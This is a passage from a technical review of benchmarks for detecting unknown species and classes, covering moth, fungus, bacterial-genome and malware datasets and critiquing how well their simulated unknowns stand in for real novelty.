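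COOD, unrelated to the C-OOD test set for ImageNet, is a second classifier that combines 19 novelty measures. Hogeweg and colleagues trained it on labelled images from the same sets of unknowns and tested it on the remaining fifth, so part of its lead over MSP may come from training on examples of those unknowns. The test included only 230 images of foreign vertebrates.

### Known species and three kinds of unknown

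The known moths in Open-Insect come from a dataset by Jain, Cunha and colleagues (2024), *Insect Identification in the Wild*. Regional specialists listed the moths that could occur in northeastern North America, western Europe and Central America. Jain and colleagues then collected photographs of the listed species from GBIF, removed those of eggs and caterpillars, and dropped any species with fewer than five images. They used photographs taken anywhere in the world, so the regions determine only which species are known.

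| | Northeastern North America | Western Europe | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known species | 2,497 | 2,603 | 636 |
| Training images of known species | 870,336 | 1,177,125 | 72,188 |
| Local unknown species | 617 | 458 | 1,724 |
| Test images of local unknowns | 113,634 | 78,648 | 111,879 |

To find local unknowns, Chen and colleagues widened the rectangle around each region by 1 degree of latitude and 3 degrees of longitude. They added more from east to west because the mix of species usually changes faster from north to south, with the climate. Three degrees of longitude is about 330 km in Panama but about 190 km in Denmark. The team then took every moth species in their collection with any record in the wider rectangle, except the known species. These local unknowns stand for the known species' undocumented relatives, which have either no photographs or no scientific name.

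The non-local unknowns are 4,662 moth species recorded in Australia, with 95,597 images. They represent species that people have introduced to a region or that have recently invaded it. Chen and colleagues picked Australia because it is isolated and far from all three regions. But real invaders often come from places with a similar climate. The spongy moth, for example, is a serious forest pest in North America that came from Europe. Australian moths may therefore be easier to detect than a typical invader.

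The third set has 35,000 images of non-moths, mostly other insects, with some spiders and their relatives. They represent the animals that moth survey cameras record unintentionally. Of the animals that Jain and colleagues labelled in camera-trap photographs, 70% were not moths.

The list of local unknowns covers the whole wider rectangle, not just the added border, so a moth that the specialists left off their checklist can count as a local unknown even if it lives in the middle of the region. Central America has almost three times as many local unknowns as known species, which suggests that many are on the list because the checklist was short.

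### Can a neighbour stand in for a new species?

Chen and colleagues argue that each region shares its main habitats, such as tropical moist forest, with the land around it. Many of the local unknowns probably already live in the region, though nobody has recorded them there. They conclude that these species are ideal substitutes for new ones.

The first step of the argument is plausible, especially when the new arrival is a described species that has moved. Chen and Rolnick address this case in *Understanding Insect Range Shifts with Out-of-distribution Detection*, where they propose using camera traps to detect moths that are new to a region as the climate changes. Such a detector has to find described moths from just across the border. The moths that the Open-Insect team collected in Panama also support the choice of species. Of the described unknowns among them, 25 were in the team's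 worldwide collection, and 19 of those were also in the local set.

Results on species not yet recorded in a region are weaker evidence about species not yet described anywhere, because described species are not a random sample of all species. *Inferring Time‐to‐Speciation From Hybrid Zone Analysis Informs Assessments of Taxonomic Inflation* (2026) explains that taxonomists tend to notice the most distinctive species first. Species described later tend to look more like named species and to have separated from them more recently. The evidence comes from groups such as amphibians and mammals, but the reasoning should apply to moths too.

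In *Cryptic species within cryptic moths*, Chacón, Janzen and colleagues (2013) reviewed almost 1,700 Costa Rican specimens of the moth genus *Dunama* and recognised eight species, seven of them new. They separated most of the species by DNA, genitalia and life histories, which an ordinary photograph of a resting adult doesn't show. *Reading the Complex Skipper Butterfly Fauna of One Tropical Place* reports a smaller increase in two groups of Costa Rican skipper butterflies. Researchers had counted 303 species by appearance, and DNA would raise the number to 347 if every genetic split is a real species. Early results for several poorly studied groups of small moths suggested a much larger increase.

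An animal's size and where it lives also affect whether its species has been named. According to *Taxonomic description curves of major lineages* (2025), taxonomists began describing groups of larger animals sooner, and they know the species of Europe, the United States, Canada and Russia better than those elsewhere. Two of the three Open-Insect regions are in these better-known places, where undescribed moths should be scarcest.

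The local unknowns are also well photographed, averaging 184 test images per species in northeastern North America and 65 in Central America. AUROC pools the images, so a common moth with hundreds of photographs counts for far more than a rare one with five. An undescribed species is unlikely to be common.

Most of these differences suggest that undescribed moths are harder to detect than described neighbours. The opposite may be true in the tropics, where taxonomists have had less time to describe even the conspicuous species, so some new moths may look quite unlike anything in the training set. The local unknowns are probably still the best substitute available in large numbers, but a good score on them is weak evidence that a model can detect moths like *Dunama*.

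### Results for 38 methods

For each region, Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 classifiers from scratch. The classifiers correctly identified roughly 90% of images of known species in northeastern North America, 88% in western Europe and 85% in Central America. The team then compared 38 detection methods, including two of its own. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, of a selection of these methods on local unknowns, Australian moths and non-moths, in that order.

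| Method | Northeastern North America | Western Europe | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.7 / 93.6 / 94.3 | 86.0 / 93.2 / 94.5 | 86.7 / 88.0 / 89.0 |
| MLS | 73.8 / 79.4 / 91.4 | 70.7 / 77.2 / 89.3 | 86.5 / 87.9 / 91.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 64.3 / 69.0 / 70.3 | 67.3 / 71.1 / 74.8 | 80.9 / 81.8 / 88.3 |
| ASH | 72.5 / 78.0 / 91.5 | 69.2 / 75.9 / 89.1 | 82.9 / 84.5 / 92.0 |
| LogitNorm | 80.6 / 87.3 / 95.3 | 80.8 / 87.7 / 95.6 | 87.6 / 89.5 / 90.5 |
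| Energy, with auxiliary moths | 87.4 / 95.1 / 92.5 | 84.6 / 94.8 / 89.5 | 90.0 / 93.8 / 91.2 |

MSP and two methods derived from it were the best post-hoc methods for unknown moths in nearly every test. ASH had beaten MSP by more than ten points on the far unknowns in OpenOOD, but here it was 14 points worse on local moths in northeastern North America. LogitNorm, which trains the classifier to be less overconfident, helped a little with non-moths in the two large regions but did worse than MSP on unknown moths.

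MLS was the best-performing score at most distances in the bird and insect tests by Lang and colleagues, yet it trails MSP by 13 points on local moths in northeastern North America and by 15 in western Europe. In Central America the two are almost equal. The cause is unclear, but someone choosing a score for a new survey can't safely assume that the one that performs best on one species benchmark will also do so on another.

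The nearest-neighbour score can also vary widely between training runs, which the averages don't show. Chen and colleagues trained three classifiers per region, identical except for randomness in training. On local moths in northeastern North America, the score had an AUROC of 76.6% with the first classifier, 39.5% with the second and 76.9% with the third. On non-moths, it had 20.4% with the second and about 95% with the other two. Two other scores also failed with the second classifier, but MSP's results barely changed between runs. A survey team that trained only one network could easily get one like the second, and would need labelled unknowns to find out.

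Small leads in this comparison are weak evidence that one method is better than another. Chen and colleagues trained each of the more elaborate methods only once. Some of these methods can be combined with any of four scores, and for those the main results give the best combination. In northeastern North America, the AUROC of Energy on local unknowns ranged from 81.9% to 87.4% depending on the score. Its 0.7-point lead over MSP could come from choosing the score after seeing the test results.

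Speed also matters if a detector has to process photographs for years on modest hardware. MSP processed 4,000 images in 7.5 seconds. KLM, the slowest method, took almost 20 minutes and was less accurate on unknown moths.

### How much does hop distance explain?

Local moths were generally harder to detect than Australian ones, as Chen and colleagues expected. They suggest this is because the local moths are more closely related to the known species. The next table lists the MSP gap alongside the share of test images that show 1-hop species, which are in the same genus as a known species.

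| | Northeastern North America | Western Europe | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-hop share of local images | 58% | 56% | 42% |
| 1-hop share of Australian images | 12% | 18% | 4% |
| Difference in share | 46 points | 38 points | 38 points |
| MSP AUROC, Australian minus local | 6.9 points | 7.2 points | 1.3 points |

Western Europe and Central America have the same difference in 1-hop share, but the AUROC gap is more than five times as large in western Europe. Differences in hop distance alone can't explain that.

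A little algebra shows how large the mismatch is. Let s be the share of 1-hop images, A₁ the AUROC on those images and A₂ the AUROC on the more distant ones. The AUROC for the whole set is their weighted average:

AUROC = s × A₁ + (1 − s) × A₂

Suppose that only hop distance matters, so that A₁ and A₂ are the same for local and Australian moths in a given region. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

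AUROC gap = (difference in 1-hop share) × (A₂ − A₁)

A₂ − A₁ would have to be 15 points in northeastern North America (6.9 / 0.46), 19 in western Europe and only about 3 in Central America. For the birds of iNat2021-OSR, the rise from 1 hop to 2 was at least eight points. Kinship could plausibly explain most of the gap in the first two regions, but in Central America it would have to matter far less than anywhere else.

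The Australian images are the same in all three tests. MSP's AUROC on *local* moths is 86.7% in both northeastern North America and Central America, but on the Australian moths it is 93.6% in northeastern North America and 88.0% in Central America. The Australian moths are thus harder to detect in the Central American test, even though they are more distantly related to the known species there. About a quarter of the Australian images show species from families with no known Central American species, compared with 6% for northeastern North America.

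The small training set is a likely reason. The Central American classifier was trained on 636 species with about 72,000 images, roughly a twelfth as many images as its northern counterpart. It may have learned too few features to distinguish even distant moths from the species it was trained on. Adding auxiliary moths helped much more with Australian moths than with local ones, widening the gap from 1.3 to 3.8 points, which fits this explanation. But starting from ImageNet weights left MSP's gap at only one point, so better general features are not enough for every score.

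Differences between the photographs could also contribute to the gap. Most pictures of Australian moths presumably come from Australia, with Australian plants and photographers, whereas the local unknowns share more of their surroundings with the known species. Comparing local 1-hop species with Australian 1-hop species could separate these effects. If both groups were equally hard to detect, geography would matter only because it affects how closely the unknown species are related to the known ones.

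### Auxiliary moths and the genus rule

Earlier benchmarks of unknown species had no standard auxiliary data, and papers that used such data often chose different images, which made their results hard to compare. Open-Insect supplies a set for each region. The sets cover 8,000 further moth species for northeastern North America, 8,000 for western Europe and 4,000 for Central America, with 20 training images of each species.

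None of these species is among the known species or the test unknowns for that region. Chen and colleagues also excluded every genus that appears among the unknowns but not among the known species. Chen, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Set Recognition of Novel Species in Biodiversity Monitoring*, the first version of the paper, give an example from northeastern North America:

| Genus | Known species | Test unknown | Auxiliary species |
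|---|---|---|---|
| *Abagrotis* | *A. alternata* and others | *A. magnicupida* | *A. trigona* and others |
| *Xystopeplus* | none | *X. rufago* | none allowed |

If the auxiliary set contained another *Xystopeplus* species, a model could learn to treat the whole genus as unknown and then flag *X. rufago* without detecting anything new about it. That shortcut doesn't work for *Abagrotis*, because some of its species are known. The model has to learn finer differences, such as those between *A. alternata* and *A. trigona*, and then apply them to *A. magnicupida*.

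However, the rule only requires auxiliary species to belong to a different genus from the test unknowns, so the two can share a family that has no known species. A model could then learn to treat the whole family as unknown. This matters most for Central America, where such families appear in about a quarter of the Australian images but only 3% of the local ones. The shortcut may partly explain why auxiliary moths helped more with the Australian set.

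Energy, the best of the auxiliary methods on local moths in the two American regions, trains the network to produce weaker logits for auxiliary images than for known ones. Chen and colleagues also proposed two simple methods that add a second output layer. In NovelBranch, this layer has one output for each known species and a single output for all auxiliary moths, or 637 in Central America. Extended gives each auxiliary species its own output, which raises the total there to 4,636. Both methods use the second layer only in training and compute the novelty score from the original layer.

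The gains depended on how much ordinary training data was available. Energy beat MSP by 3.3 points on local moths and 5.8 on Australian ones in Central America, but by only 0.7 and 1.5 points in northeastern North America. In western Europe, Energy gained 1.6 points on Australian moths but lost 1.4 on local ones. With ImageNet weights, NovelBranch reached 92.1% on local moths in Central America. Tan and colleagues reached 95.8% in 2026 with CUBE, which also uses auxiliary moths, but their newer network scored 92.9% without them.

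Chen and colleagues tested whether the choice of auxiliary images matters by retraining Energy for Central America with TinyImageNet in place of the moth images. AUROC fell by 4.8 points on local moths, to 85.3%, and by 5.5 points on Australian moths, to 88.2%. MSP does about as well without any auxiliary images, so pictures of everyday objects and other animals did not clearly help detect moths.

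On non-moths, however, TinyImageNet raised AUROC by 2.5 points. TinyImageNet includes classes such as dragonflies and grasshoppers, and the non-moths in Open-Insect come from some of the same groups, so the gain probably doesn't reflect better novelty detection. Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of overlap between auxiliary and test classes in the first OpenOOD.

### Does a detector trained on unknown moths still face novelty?

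Open-Insect does test the detection of real novelty at the level of species. *A. magnicupida* is absent from both the known and the auxiliary images, so the detector can't have memorised it. Using auxiliary moths is also realistic, because a survey team in Panama can download photographs of moths from other countries before it switches on the cameras.

But the detector was trained on thousands of examples of the kind of moth it must flag. The auxiliary moths and the test unknowns come from the same worldwide collection, in which every species has a name and at least five usable photographs. The scores therefore support only the fairly narrow claim that a model trained on many unlisted moths can detect other unlisted moths from that collection. Whether it can also detect undescribed species depends on how well the collection covers their appearance.

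Chen and colleagues varied the number of auxiliary species while keeping the total at 80,000 images. Detection improved when the images covered more species, with fewer photographs of each, and the effect was somewhat stronger for local moths than for Australian ones. This may be because a wider selection is more likely to include something close to a given unknown species. If so, the auxiliary images would help less in detecting a new moth from a poorly photographed group.

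Training on unknown moths seems to have made Energy worse at flagging non-moths, such as beetles and flies, in two regions. Its AUROC on non-moths was 89.5% in western Europe, compared with 94.5% for MSP, and 92.5% in northeastern North America, compared with 94.3%. In Central America, Energy did better than MSP. A team that uses auxiliary moths may want to filter out other insects first.

Location data can create a more obvious shortcut. When Tan and colleagues added each photograph's coordinates, AUROC on Australian moths rose from 98.7% to 99.7%. Coordinates are useful evidence in a real survey, but here a detector can flag a moth as unknown from its Australian latitude alone, regardless of its appearance. That shortcut would fail for an invasive moth photographed in Panama, because its coordinates would be Panamanian.

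### Masking the moth or the background

A detector might respond to the leaf or wall behind the moth. Chen and colleagues tested this on images from Central America. They used one model to find the insect in each picture and another to trace its outline, then filled in either the insect or the background. After checking the results by eye, they had 859 usable images of known moths and 1,433 of local unknowns. They ran the ordinary classifier on these, with MSP as the novelty score.

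| Image shown to the classifier | AUROC | Accuracy on known species |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.0% | 71.0% |
| Moth masked | 46.6% | 1.6% |
| Background masked | 76.0% | 64.1% |

When the moth was masked, the classifier could identify almost no species, and the novelty score did slightly worse than chance. Removing the background and leaving only the moth lowered AUROC by just four points. The missing background may explain little of that drop, because the automatic outlines often left out legs and antennae, so these were removed too.

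The second result is the stronger evidence, because the detector reached 76% with almost nothing but the moth to go on. The first is weaker because a moth-shaped patch of flat colour is unlike anything in the training set, so the classifier might fail on it even if it does use backgrounds in normal photographs. The second result still does not rule out cues on the insect itself, such as the spread wings of a pinned museum specimen. The checked images also seem to be harder than average, since AUROC was 80.0% on the unaltered versions and 86.7% on the full local set.

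The masking test covered only local unknowns, whose backgrounds are least likely to reveal that they are unknown. The surroundings of Australian moths and non-moths differ more from those of the known species, and masking those images would show whether the background contributes to their higher scores. Repeating the test with a detector trained on auxiliary moths would also be useful. An ordinary classifier learns only to tell known species apart, but auxiliary training rewards any difference between known and auxiliary photographs, including the background.

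## Splits by date: classes first recorded after the training period

In a split by date, the researcher chooses only a cut-off date. The classifier trains on records from before that date, and the unknown classes are those first recorded after it. This is much like the work of a survey team, which trains a classifier on the photographs it has today and uses it on next year's. The cut-off also keeps the test photographs out of training, as long as any pretrained network learned only from older images.

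### Danish fungi after 2021

The main image benchmark of this kind comes from Picek, Janoušková and colleagues (2025), in *FungiTastic*. They used the Atlas of Danish Fungi, a project to which the public has submitted finds for about 20 years and whose experts check the species names. Each find, or observation, has one or more photographs of a single specimen. Finds up to the end of 2021 are for training, those from 2022 for validation and those from 2023 for testing. The supplement to *FungiTastic* (2025) gives these counts:

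| | Training (to 2021) | Validation (2022) | Test (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 246,884 | 47,450 | 50,084 |
| Photographs | 433,702 | 96,756 | 97,551 |
| Species | 2,829 | 3,360 | 3,349 |
| Unknown species | none | 1,053 | 1,000 |

Unknown species are 30% of the species in the test but only about 3.4% of the observations. They average fewer than two observations each, compared with about 21 for known species. That imbalance is more realistic than the even mix of known and unknown in the CUB and iNat2021-OSR tests.

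### How many of the unknown species are late arrivals?

The benchmark's website, *Open-set Classification*, describes the unknowns as species first observed in 2022 (validation) or 2023 (test). The published counts don't fit that description. Picek and colleagues removed every species with fewer than five training observations from the main training set and put it in a separate dataset for learning from few examples. But they also label any species without examples in the main training set as unknown. Four invented species show what follows:

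| Observations to 2021 | In 2022 | In 2023 | Role in the open-set test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 6 | known |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | unknown, though people had already photographed it |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | unknown in both validation and test |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | unknown in the test only |

The second row describes the most common kind of unknown species. The main training set has 2,829 species and the set of rare ones has 2,427, so the Atlas had records of 5,256 species by the end of 2021. The whole dataset contains 6,034 species, so at most 778 can have been first recorded in 2022 or 2023. Since there are 1,678 unknown species, at least 900 of them, more than half, must have had between one and four observations before the cut-off.

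The third row is common too. The validation and test sets have 2,053 unknown species when counted separately, but only 1,678 different ones, so 375 species appear in both. More than a third of the test unknowns had already appeared in 2022, and anyone who tunes a detector on the validation set is tuning it partly on species used to test it.

All these species are valid unknowns, since the main classifier never trained on them. But the 900 were held out because they had fewer than the designers' minimum of five observations, not because they were first recorded after the training period. A real survey team with three good photographs of a rare fungus would probably use them for training.

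Even a species that really was first recorded after the training period is usually new only to the Atlas. For example, a mushroom known in Sweden for a century becomes an unknown class when someone first photographs it in Jutland. First records also depend on how much people search. The Atlas data for 2022 contain almost a fifth as many observations as the training data for all earlier years, so some species were probably first recorded that year because more people were searching, or because a specialist had started studying a neglected group.

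### Baseline scores on the fungi

Picek and colleagues tested two networks. They trained BEiT, a vision transformer, on the fungus photographs, and it correctly identified 75.3% of the test images of known species. For DINOv2, a general-purpose network, they trained only a final layer on top of its features. They combined each network with MSP, MLS and a nearest-mean score, which is the distance from a new image's features to the closest average for a known species. Figures are percentages, and TNR95 is 100 minus FPR95, so higher is better.

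| Score | BEiT, AUROC | BEiT, TNR95 | DINOv2, AUROC | DINOv2, TNR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8 | 25.3 | 82.4 | 32.5 |
| MLS | 83.9 | 27.7 | 74.5 | 36.9 |
| Nearest mean | 73.9 | 23.2 | 69.2 | 12.1 |

On the fungi, MLS has an AUROC four points higher than MSP with BEiT and eight points lower with DINOv2, but its TNR95 is better with both models. Picek and colleagues call the results inconclusive, so the fungi data do not resolve the conflicting results from iNat2021-OSR and Open-Insect on which score is better.

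Because the unknowns appear at their natural frequency, we can estimate how a detector with an AUROC of 83.9% would perform in practice. Picek and colleagues do not specify whether known or unknown images are the positive class in TNR95, so there are two cases. If unknowns are positive, a threshold that catches 95% of them wrongly flags 72% of known images. At those rates, the detector would flag about 1,600 unknown finds and 35,000 known ones among the observations of 2023, a precision of 4%. An expert who checked finds at random would achieve 3.4%. If known images are positive, the detector flags 28% of unknowns and 5% of knowns, a precision of about 16%. That would be a useful shortlist, but it would miss nearly three-quarters of the unknown finds.

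Detection is difficult partly because many known species are almost as rare as the unknown ones. BEiT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 44.5% when averaged over species, so the network does much worse on rare species than its overall accuracy suggests. Species with fewer than five training observations count as unknown, but no detector could be expected to respond very differently to a species with four observations and one with five.

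### FungiCLEF in 2025 and 2026

FungiCLEF, a yearly contest based on the same Atlas, began as an open-set test in which entries had to handle images of unknown species (Picek, 2022). In the 2024 edition, the training set had 1,604 species and the validation set had 2,713 (FungiCLEF, 2024), so at least 1,109 of the validation species were not in the training set.

The 2025 contest dropped the unknown class. *Overview of FungiCLEF 2025* (Janouskova, Matas and Picek, 2025) reports that 74 teams competed to name the rare species from FungiTastic, each with one to four training observations. The winning team included the right species in its five guesses for 78.9% of the hidden test observations, compared with 26.7% for the better of two simple baselines.

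These results are relevant to the 900 species above, which come from the same pool of 2,427, though they do not measure novelty detection. The same fungus can be a known class in the contest and an unknown class in the open-set benchmark. The winning score suggests that a few labelled photographs are often enough for a model to include the right species in a short list of guesses. If so, treating such species as unknown discards useful data.

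LifeCLEF, the organisation behind FungiCLEF, had no fungus contest in 2026. Its five challenges that year were on individual animals, wildlife sounds, marine images, plant pests and plants (LifeCLEF, 2026).

### Bacteria by the year of their first genome

An earlier benchmark applies a date split to DNA instead of photographs. A laboratory that sequences a patient's blood sample gets short fragments of DNA and wants to know which bacteria they came from. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria that are still unknown. They downloaded 11,672 bacterial genomes from a public database, treated each genus as a class, and used two cut-offs:

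| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | before 2011 | 2011 to 2015 | from 2016 |
| Known classes | 10 genera, such as *Salmonella* | later genomes of the same 10 | later genomes of the same 10 |
| Unknown classes | none | 60 genera new in this period | 60 other genera new in this period |

A model was trained on genome fragments of 250 letters to predict each letter from the ones before it. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the letters gives the likelihood of the whole fragment, and a low likelihood should suggest an unknown genus. This method detected unknown genera poorly, with an AUROC of 62.6%. The likelihood depended heavily on the fragment's share of the letters G and C, which varies widely among bacteria but is often similar in related groups. An unknown bacterium could therefore look familiar if its share of G and C was similar to that of known bacteria.

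To correct for this, Ren and colleagues trained a second, "background" model on the same fragments after randomly changing some of the letters. The changes destroy most of the patterns specific to a genus but leave enough of the overall composition for the model to learn. The novelty score then compares the two models:

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

Here p₀ is the background model's likelihood, and a low log-likelihood ratio suggests an unknown genus. Suppose fragment A has log-likelihoods of −320 under the main model and −322 under the background model, and fragment B has −335 and −343. A is more likely than B under the main model, but it is nearly as likely under the background model, so A's composition explains most of its score. The log-likelihood ratio is 2 for A and 8 for B, so B is the more familiar fragment by this measure.

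The likelihood ratio raised AUROC to 75.5%, compared with 63.4% for MSP and 69.5% for a group of 20 classifiers. The Mahalanobis score, at 52.5%, was close to guessing. As with birds, unknown genera tended to be easier to detect when they were further from the known ones. For the likelihood ratio, detection had a correlation of 0.57 with genetic distance from the nearest known genus.

The two cut-offs also provide separate unknown classes for validation, which the Semantic Shift Benchmark lacks. Ren and colleagues chose their method's settings on genera from 2011 to 2015 and tested on later ones. No unknown class appears in both sets, unlike in FungiTastic. One version of the likelihood ratio had an AUROC of 76.3% on the validation genera and 72.7% on the test genera, so it kept most of its performance on the later genera.

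However, a genus counts as "discovered" when the database receives its first genome from it, so the test genera include *Brevibacterium*, which bacteriologists named in 1953. The benchmark keeps the realistic order in which the genera arrived, but it removes the rarity that a date split would otherwise preserve. Ren and colleagues picked the genera with the most data, took 100,000 fragments from each and tested on equal numbers of known and unknown fragments.

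### Random and time-ordered tests of malware

Direct comparisons of random and time-ordered tests are easier to find in computer security. Analysts sort malicious programs into families that share code or behaviour, and new families keep appearing. *TESSERACT* (2024) explains why a random split is misleading for such data. The split is likely to put at least one sample of every family into training, whereas a real system's training data lacks families that emerge after its release.

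In *AndroTruth*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two classifiers on 8,172 malicious Android apps from 187 families, which they labelled using experts' published reports. With random splits, both classifiers named the right family about 97% of the time. When they trained on apps from before 2020, 2021 or 2022 and tested on later apps from families in the training data, accuracy fell to between 8% and 33%.

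The gap is large, but time is not the only difference between the tests. The time-ordered ones also cover only 28 to 40 families and have smaller training sets. In a variant in *AndroTruth* where the classifiers trained only on the families in the test, one classifier scored 3% with the 2021 cut-off and 76% with the 2022 cut-off.

*Better Call Graphs* (2025) makes a cleaner comparison by splitting the same collection of Android apps both randomly and by date. Averaged over the methods tested, accuracy at naming the type of malware was 74.9% with the random split and 56.4% with the split by date. The F1 score averaged over types fell from 15.2 to 5.1.

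Neither comparison measures the detection of unknown classes. Bai and colleagues ran their classifiers on apps from families absent from training, but examined only which known families the classifiers assigned them to. With the 2020 cut-off, one classifier put 41% of these apps into a single known family. Without a novelty score, the results can't show whether a detector would have caught these mistakes.

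*EMBER2024* (2025) includes 2,709 malicious files from 75 families that are missing from its training period. A classifier that separates malicious files from harmless ones had an AUPR of 89.9% on them, and the paper reports that performance clearly degrades for new families. This task differs from open-set recognition because a new family still belongs to a class the classifier has learned, malicious files.

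In the malware data, the share of apps from new families also depends heavily on the cut-off. In *AndroTruth*, 79% of the apps after the 2020 cut-off belong to new families, but only 29% of those after the 2021 cut-off do. Moving the cut-off by one year would therefore change a detector's precision a great deal, even if its ability to recognise new families stayed the same. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) calls a related problem "temporal luck", in which a method scores well because its training period was unusually informative or because little changed in the months afterwards. FungiTastic has a single training cut-off, so a small lead on it could be luck of this kind. Repeating the test with several cut-offs would help to check.

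### Known classes change too

Known classes can also look different after the cut-off. The *Avast-CTU Public CAPE Dataset* (2022) splits its malware samples at August 2019. Its baseline classifier recognised only 2.35% of the later samples of Emotet, a family it had trained on, because the program files' characteristics had changed. This is covariate shift, so a detector that flagged the new Emotet files as an unknown family would be wrong.

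Photographs change over time as people buy better phones and new observers join a project. The effect on a detector's score depends on when the known test images were taken. If the known images were old and the unknown ones recent, a detector could score well by recognising the newer cameras. FungiTastic and the bacterial benchmark avoid this by taking known and unknown test samples from the same period. Changes over time should then mostly cause false alarms on known classes and lower the AUROC, as they would in real use.

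Known and unknown images can differ in some ways even when they come from the same year. If the published image counts for FungiTastic are right, finds of unknown species in the 2023 test have about 3.4 photographs each, compared with 1.9 for known species. Some finds include a microscope picture of the spores, and people may be more likely to add one when they can't identify a fungus. A detector could then score well on unknown species partly by flagging microscope pictures.

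Random splits have the opposite problem, because they can make known test images look too familiar. According to *WildlifeReID-10k* (2024), a dataset for recognising individual animals, a random split can put very similar pictures into both training and test sets. If an animal is photographed twice in one minute and one picture is used for training, the other is easy to accept as known, which would inflate AUROC. The dataset holds out about 5% of the individuals as unknowns. To reduce this overlap among the rest, it splits their photographs by time where dates are available and by visual similarity where they are not.

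No study seems to have compared how well detectors find unknown classes under a random and a date-based split of the same data. The malware results suggest that random splits exaggerate performance on known classes, but they don't show whether classes first recorded later are harder to detect than classes drawn at random. For fungi, the later classes could be harder or easier to detect. Some rare species are so similar that only DNA or a microscope can separate them, as Janouskova and colleagues point out. Others are slime moulds, which are not fungi and look nothing like a typical mushroom.

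The Atlas contains enough data to test whether species first recorded after the training period are harder to detect as unknown than species held out at random. Researchers could retrain the classifier without a random set of its known species, then measure AUROC separately for those species and for the late arrivals. Both measurements would use photographs from 2023 and the same images of the remaining known species. Matching the two groups by number of observations would show whether late arrivals are harder to detect for some reason other than rarity.

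## Barro Colorado Island: a test on moths likely to be undescribed

Some of the moths that Chen and colleagues collected on Barro Colorado Island probably have no scientific name, whereas a fungus first recorded in Denmark in 2023 usually has one. The island is a forested hilltop in the Panama Canal where the Smithsonian runs a research station. The team left the island's moths out of its main benchmark results and used them to check whether methods that do well on Open-Insect also detect species that are probably new to science.

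The test set has 197 images of 133 species, none of which are among the 636 species the Central American classifier learned. Fifty-nine of the 133 are probably undescribed, and the other 74 have names.

### How well the simulated unknowns cover the island

Open-Insect uses described moths recorded in and around each region, called local unknowns, as stand-ins for new species. The island's moths can be used to check how many real unknowns such a list contains. Of the 74 named species, 25 were in the team's worldwide image collection, and 19 of those 25 were also Central American local unknowns. In the first version of the paper, Chen and colleagues cite this 76% overlap to justify simulating new species with nearby described species.

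The 76% refers only to moths that were already in the image collection. As a share of all 133 unknown species on the island, the overlap is 14%:

| Unknown species on the island | Number | Share of 133 |
|---|---|---|
| Probably undescribed | 59 | 44% |
| Described, but not in the image collection | 49 | 37% |
| In the image collection, but not a local unknown | 6 | 5% |
| Also a local unknown in Open-Insect | 19 | 14% |

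So the regional rule usually selects a Panamanian moth if it has enough photographs. But four in five of the unknown species on the island were not in the collection, and the benchmark can represent them only through their relatives. Those relatives may be about as hard to detect, so the simulation may still be useful. With coverage this low, though, the 76% is weak support for calling the local unknowns ideal substitutes.

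The six species in the third row could also be in the auxiliary training data. The published rules for choosing that data do not mention the island's moths. The auxiliary set uses 4,000 of about 15,500 candidate species, so one or two of the six might be in it, which is too few to affect the results much.

### What a DNA barcode can establish

Chen and colleagues used DNA barcodes to judge that the 59 species were probably new. A DNA barcode is a standard stretch of 648 letters from a gene called COI, which nearly all animals have. The team compared each moth's barcode with its closest match in the Barcode of Life Data (BOLD) database, and counted the species as probably new if more than 1.5% of the letters (about ten) differed. The likely new species pictured in the paper all differ by more than 7%, or about 45 letters.

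This works because barcodes usually vary much less within a species than between species, a difference known as the barcode gap. For 671 species of owlet moths and their relatives in Austria, *DNA barcode library of megadiverse Austrian Noctuoidea (Lepidoptera)* reports an average divergence of 0.17% within a species and 4.95% from the nearest other species. A cut-off of 1.5% falls between these averages, but barcodes within a single species can still differ by more than 1.5%, and those of two separate species can differ by less.

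The best cut-off also varies between groups. *A DNA-Based Registry for All Animal Species* (Ratnasingham and Hebert, 2013), one of the two papers that Chen and colleagues cite for the 1.5% figure, tested 60 cut-offs on eight sets of well-studied animals. The cut-off that best reproduced the accepted species ranged from 0.7% for North American birds to 1.8% for a family of Bavarian moths. Results got steeply worse on either side of the best value, as higher cut-offs merged separate species and lower ones split single species.

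The other paper, *Probing planetary biodiversity with DNA barcodes* (Zahiri, Lafontaine and colleagues, 2017), gives an idea of how often barcodes mislead. It examined 3,565 North American species from the same superfamily as the Austrian moths. About 7% shared a barcode with another species, and a further 15% or so differed from their nearest neighbour by less than 1%. If one of these species had been undescribed, a 1.5% cut-off would have missed it. Errors in the other direction were rarer. In 3.8% of species, barcodes varied by more than 2%, so an unusual individual could look new. The most extreme case was *Virbia ferruginosa*, a tiger moth whose barcodes fell into 18 clusters, although its anatomy suggests it is a single species.

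In the tropics, the bigger problem may be gaps in the database. A moth that a taxonomist named a century ago, but that nobody has barcoded, will look as new as an undescribed one. García-Ruilova, Donoso and colleagues (2026), in *Barcoding Megadiversity*, sequenced 952,087 insects and other arthropods from ten sites in Central and South America, including Barro Colorado Island. They could assign only a small fraction to a genus and even fewer to a species. Barcodes that match no named species are therefore common there, and such a barcode is not enough to show that a species is undescribed. A specialist has to compare the specimen with the described species in its group. Chen and colleagues say that their moths have not yet been formally described and call them only "likely" new.

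The 59 could therefore include a few described moths that nobody has barcoded, and some of the 74 named species could include moths from a recently separated, undescribed species. The second error matters more for judging detectors. Recently separated species tend to have similar barcodes and often look alike, so a DNA cut-off probably misses some of the undescribed moths that are hardest to recognise. The method still has a major advantage over choosing moths that look unusual, because it doesn't rely on appearance, which is what the detector uses.

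### Counting the false alarms

The first version of the paper tested six detectors on the island's moths, including photographs of 27 known species from the same collection. For each detector, Chen and colleagues chose the threshold that catches 95% of the local unknowns in the benchmark, then applied it unchanged to the island. Recall on the unknown moths there was 90% to 97%, close to the 95% target. Precision was about 84% for most detectors.

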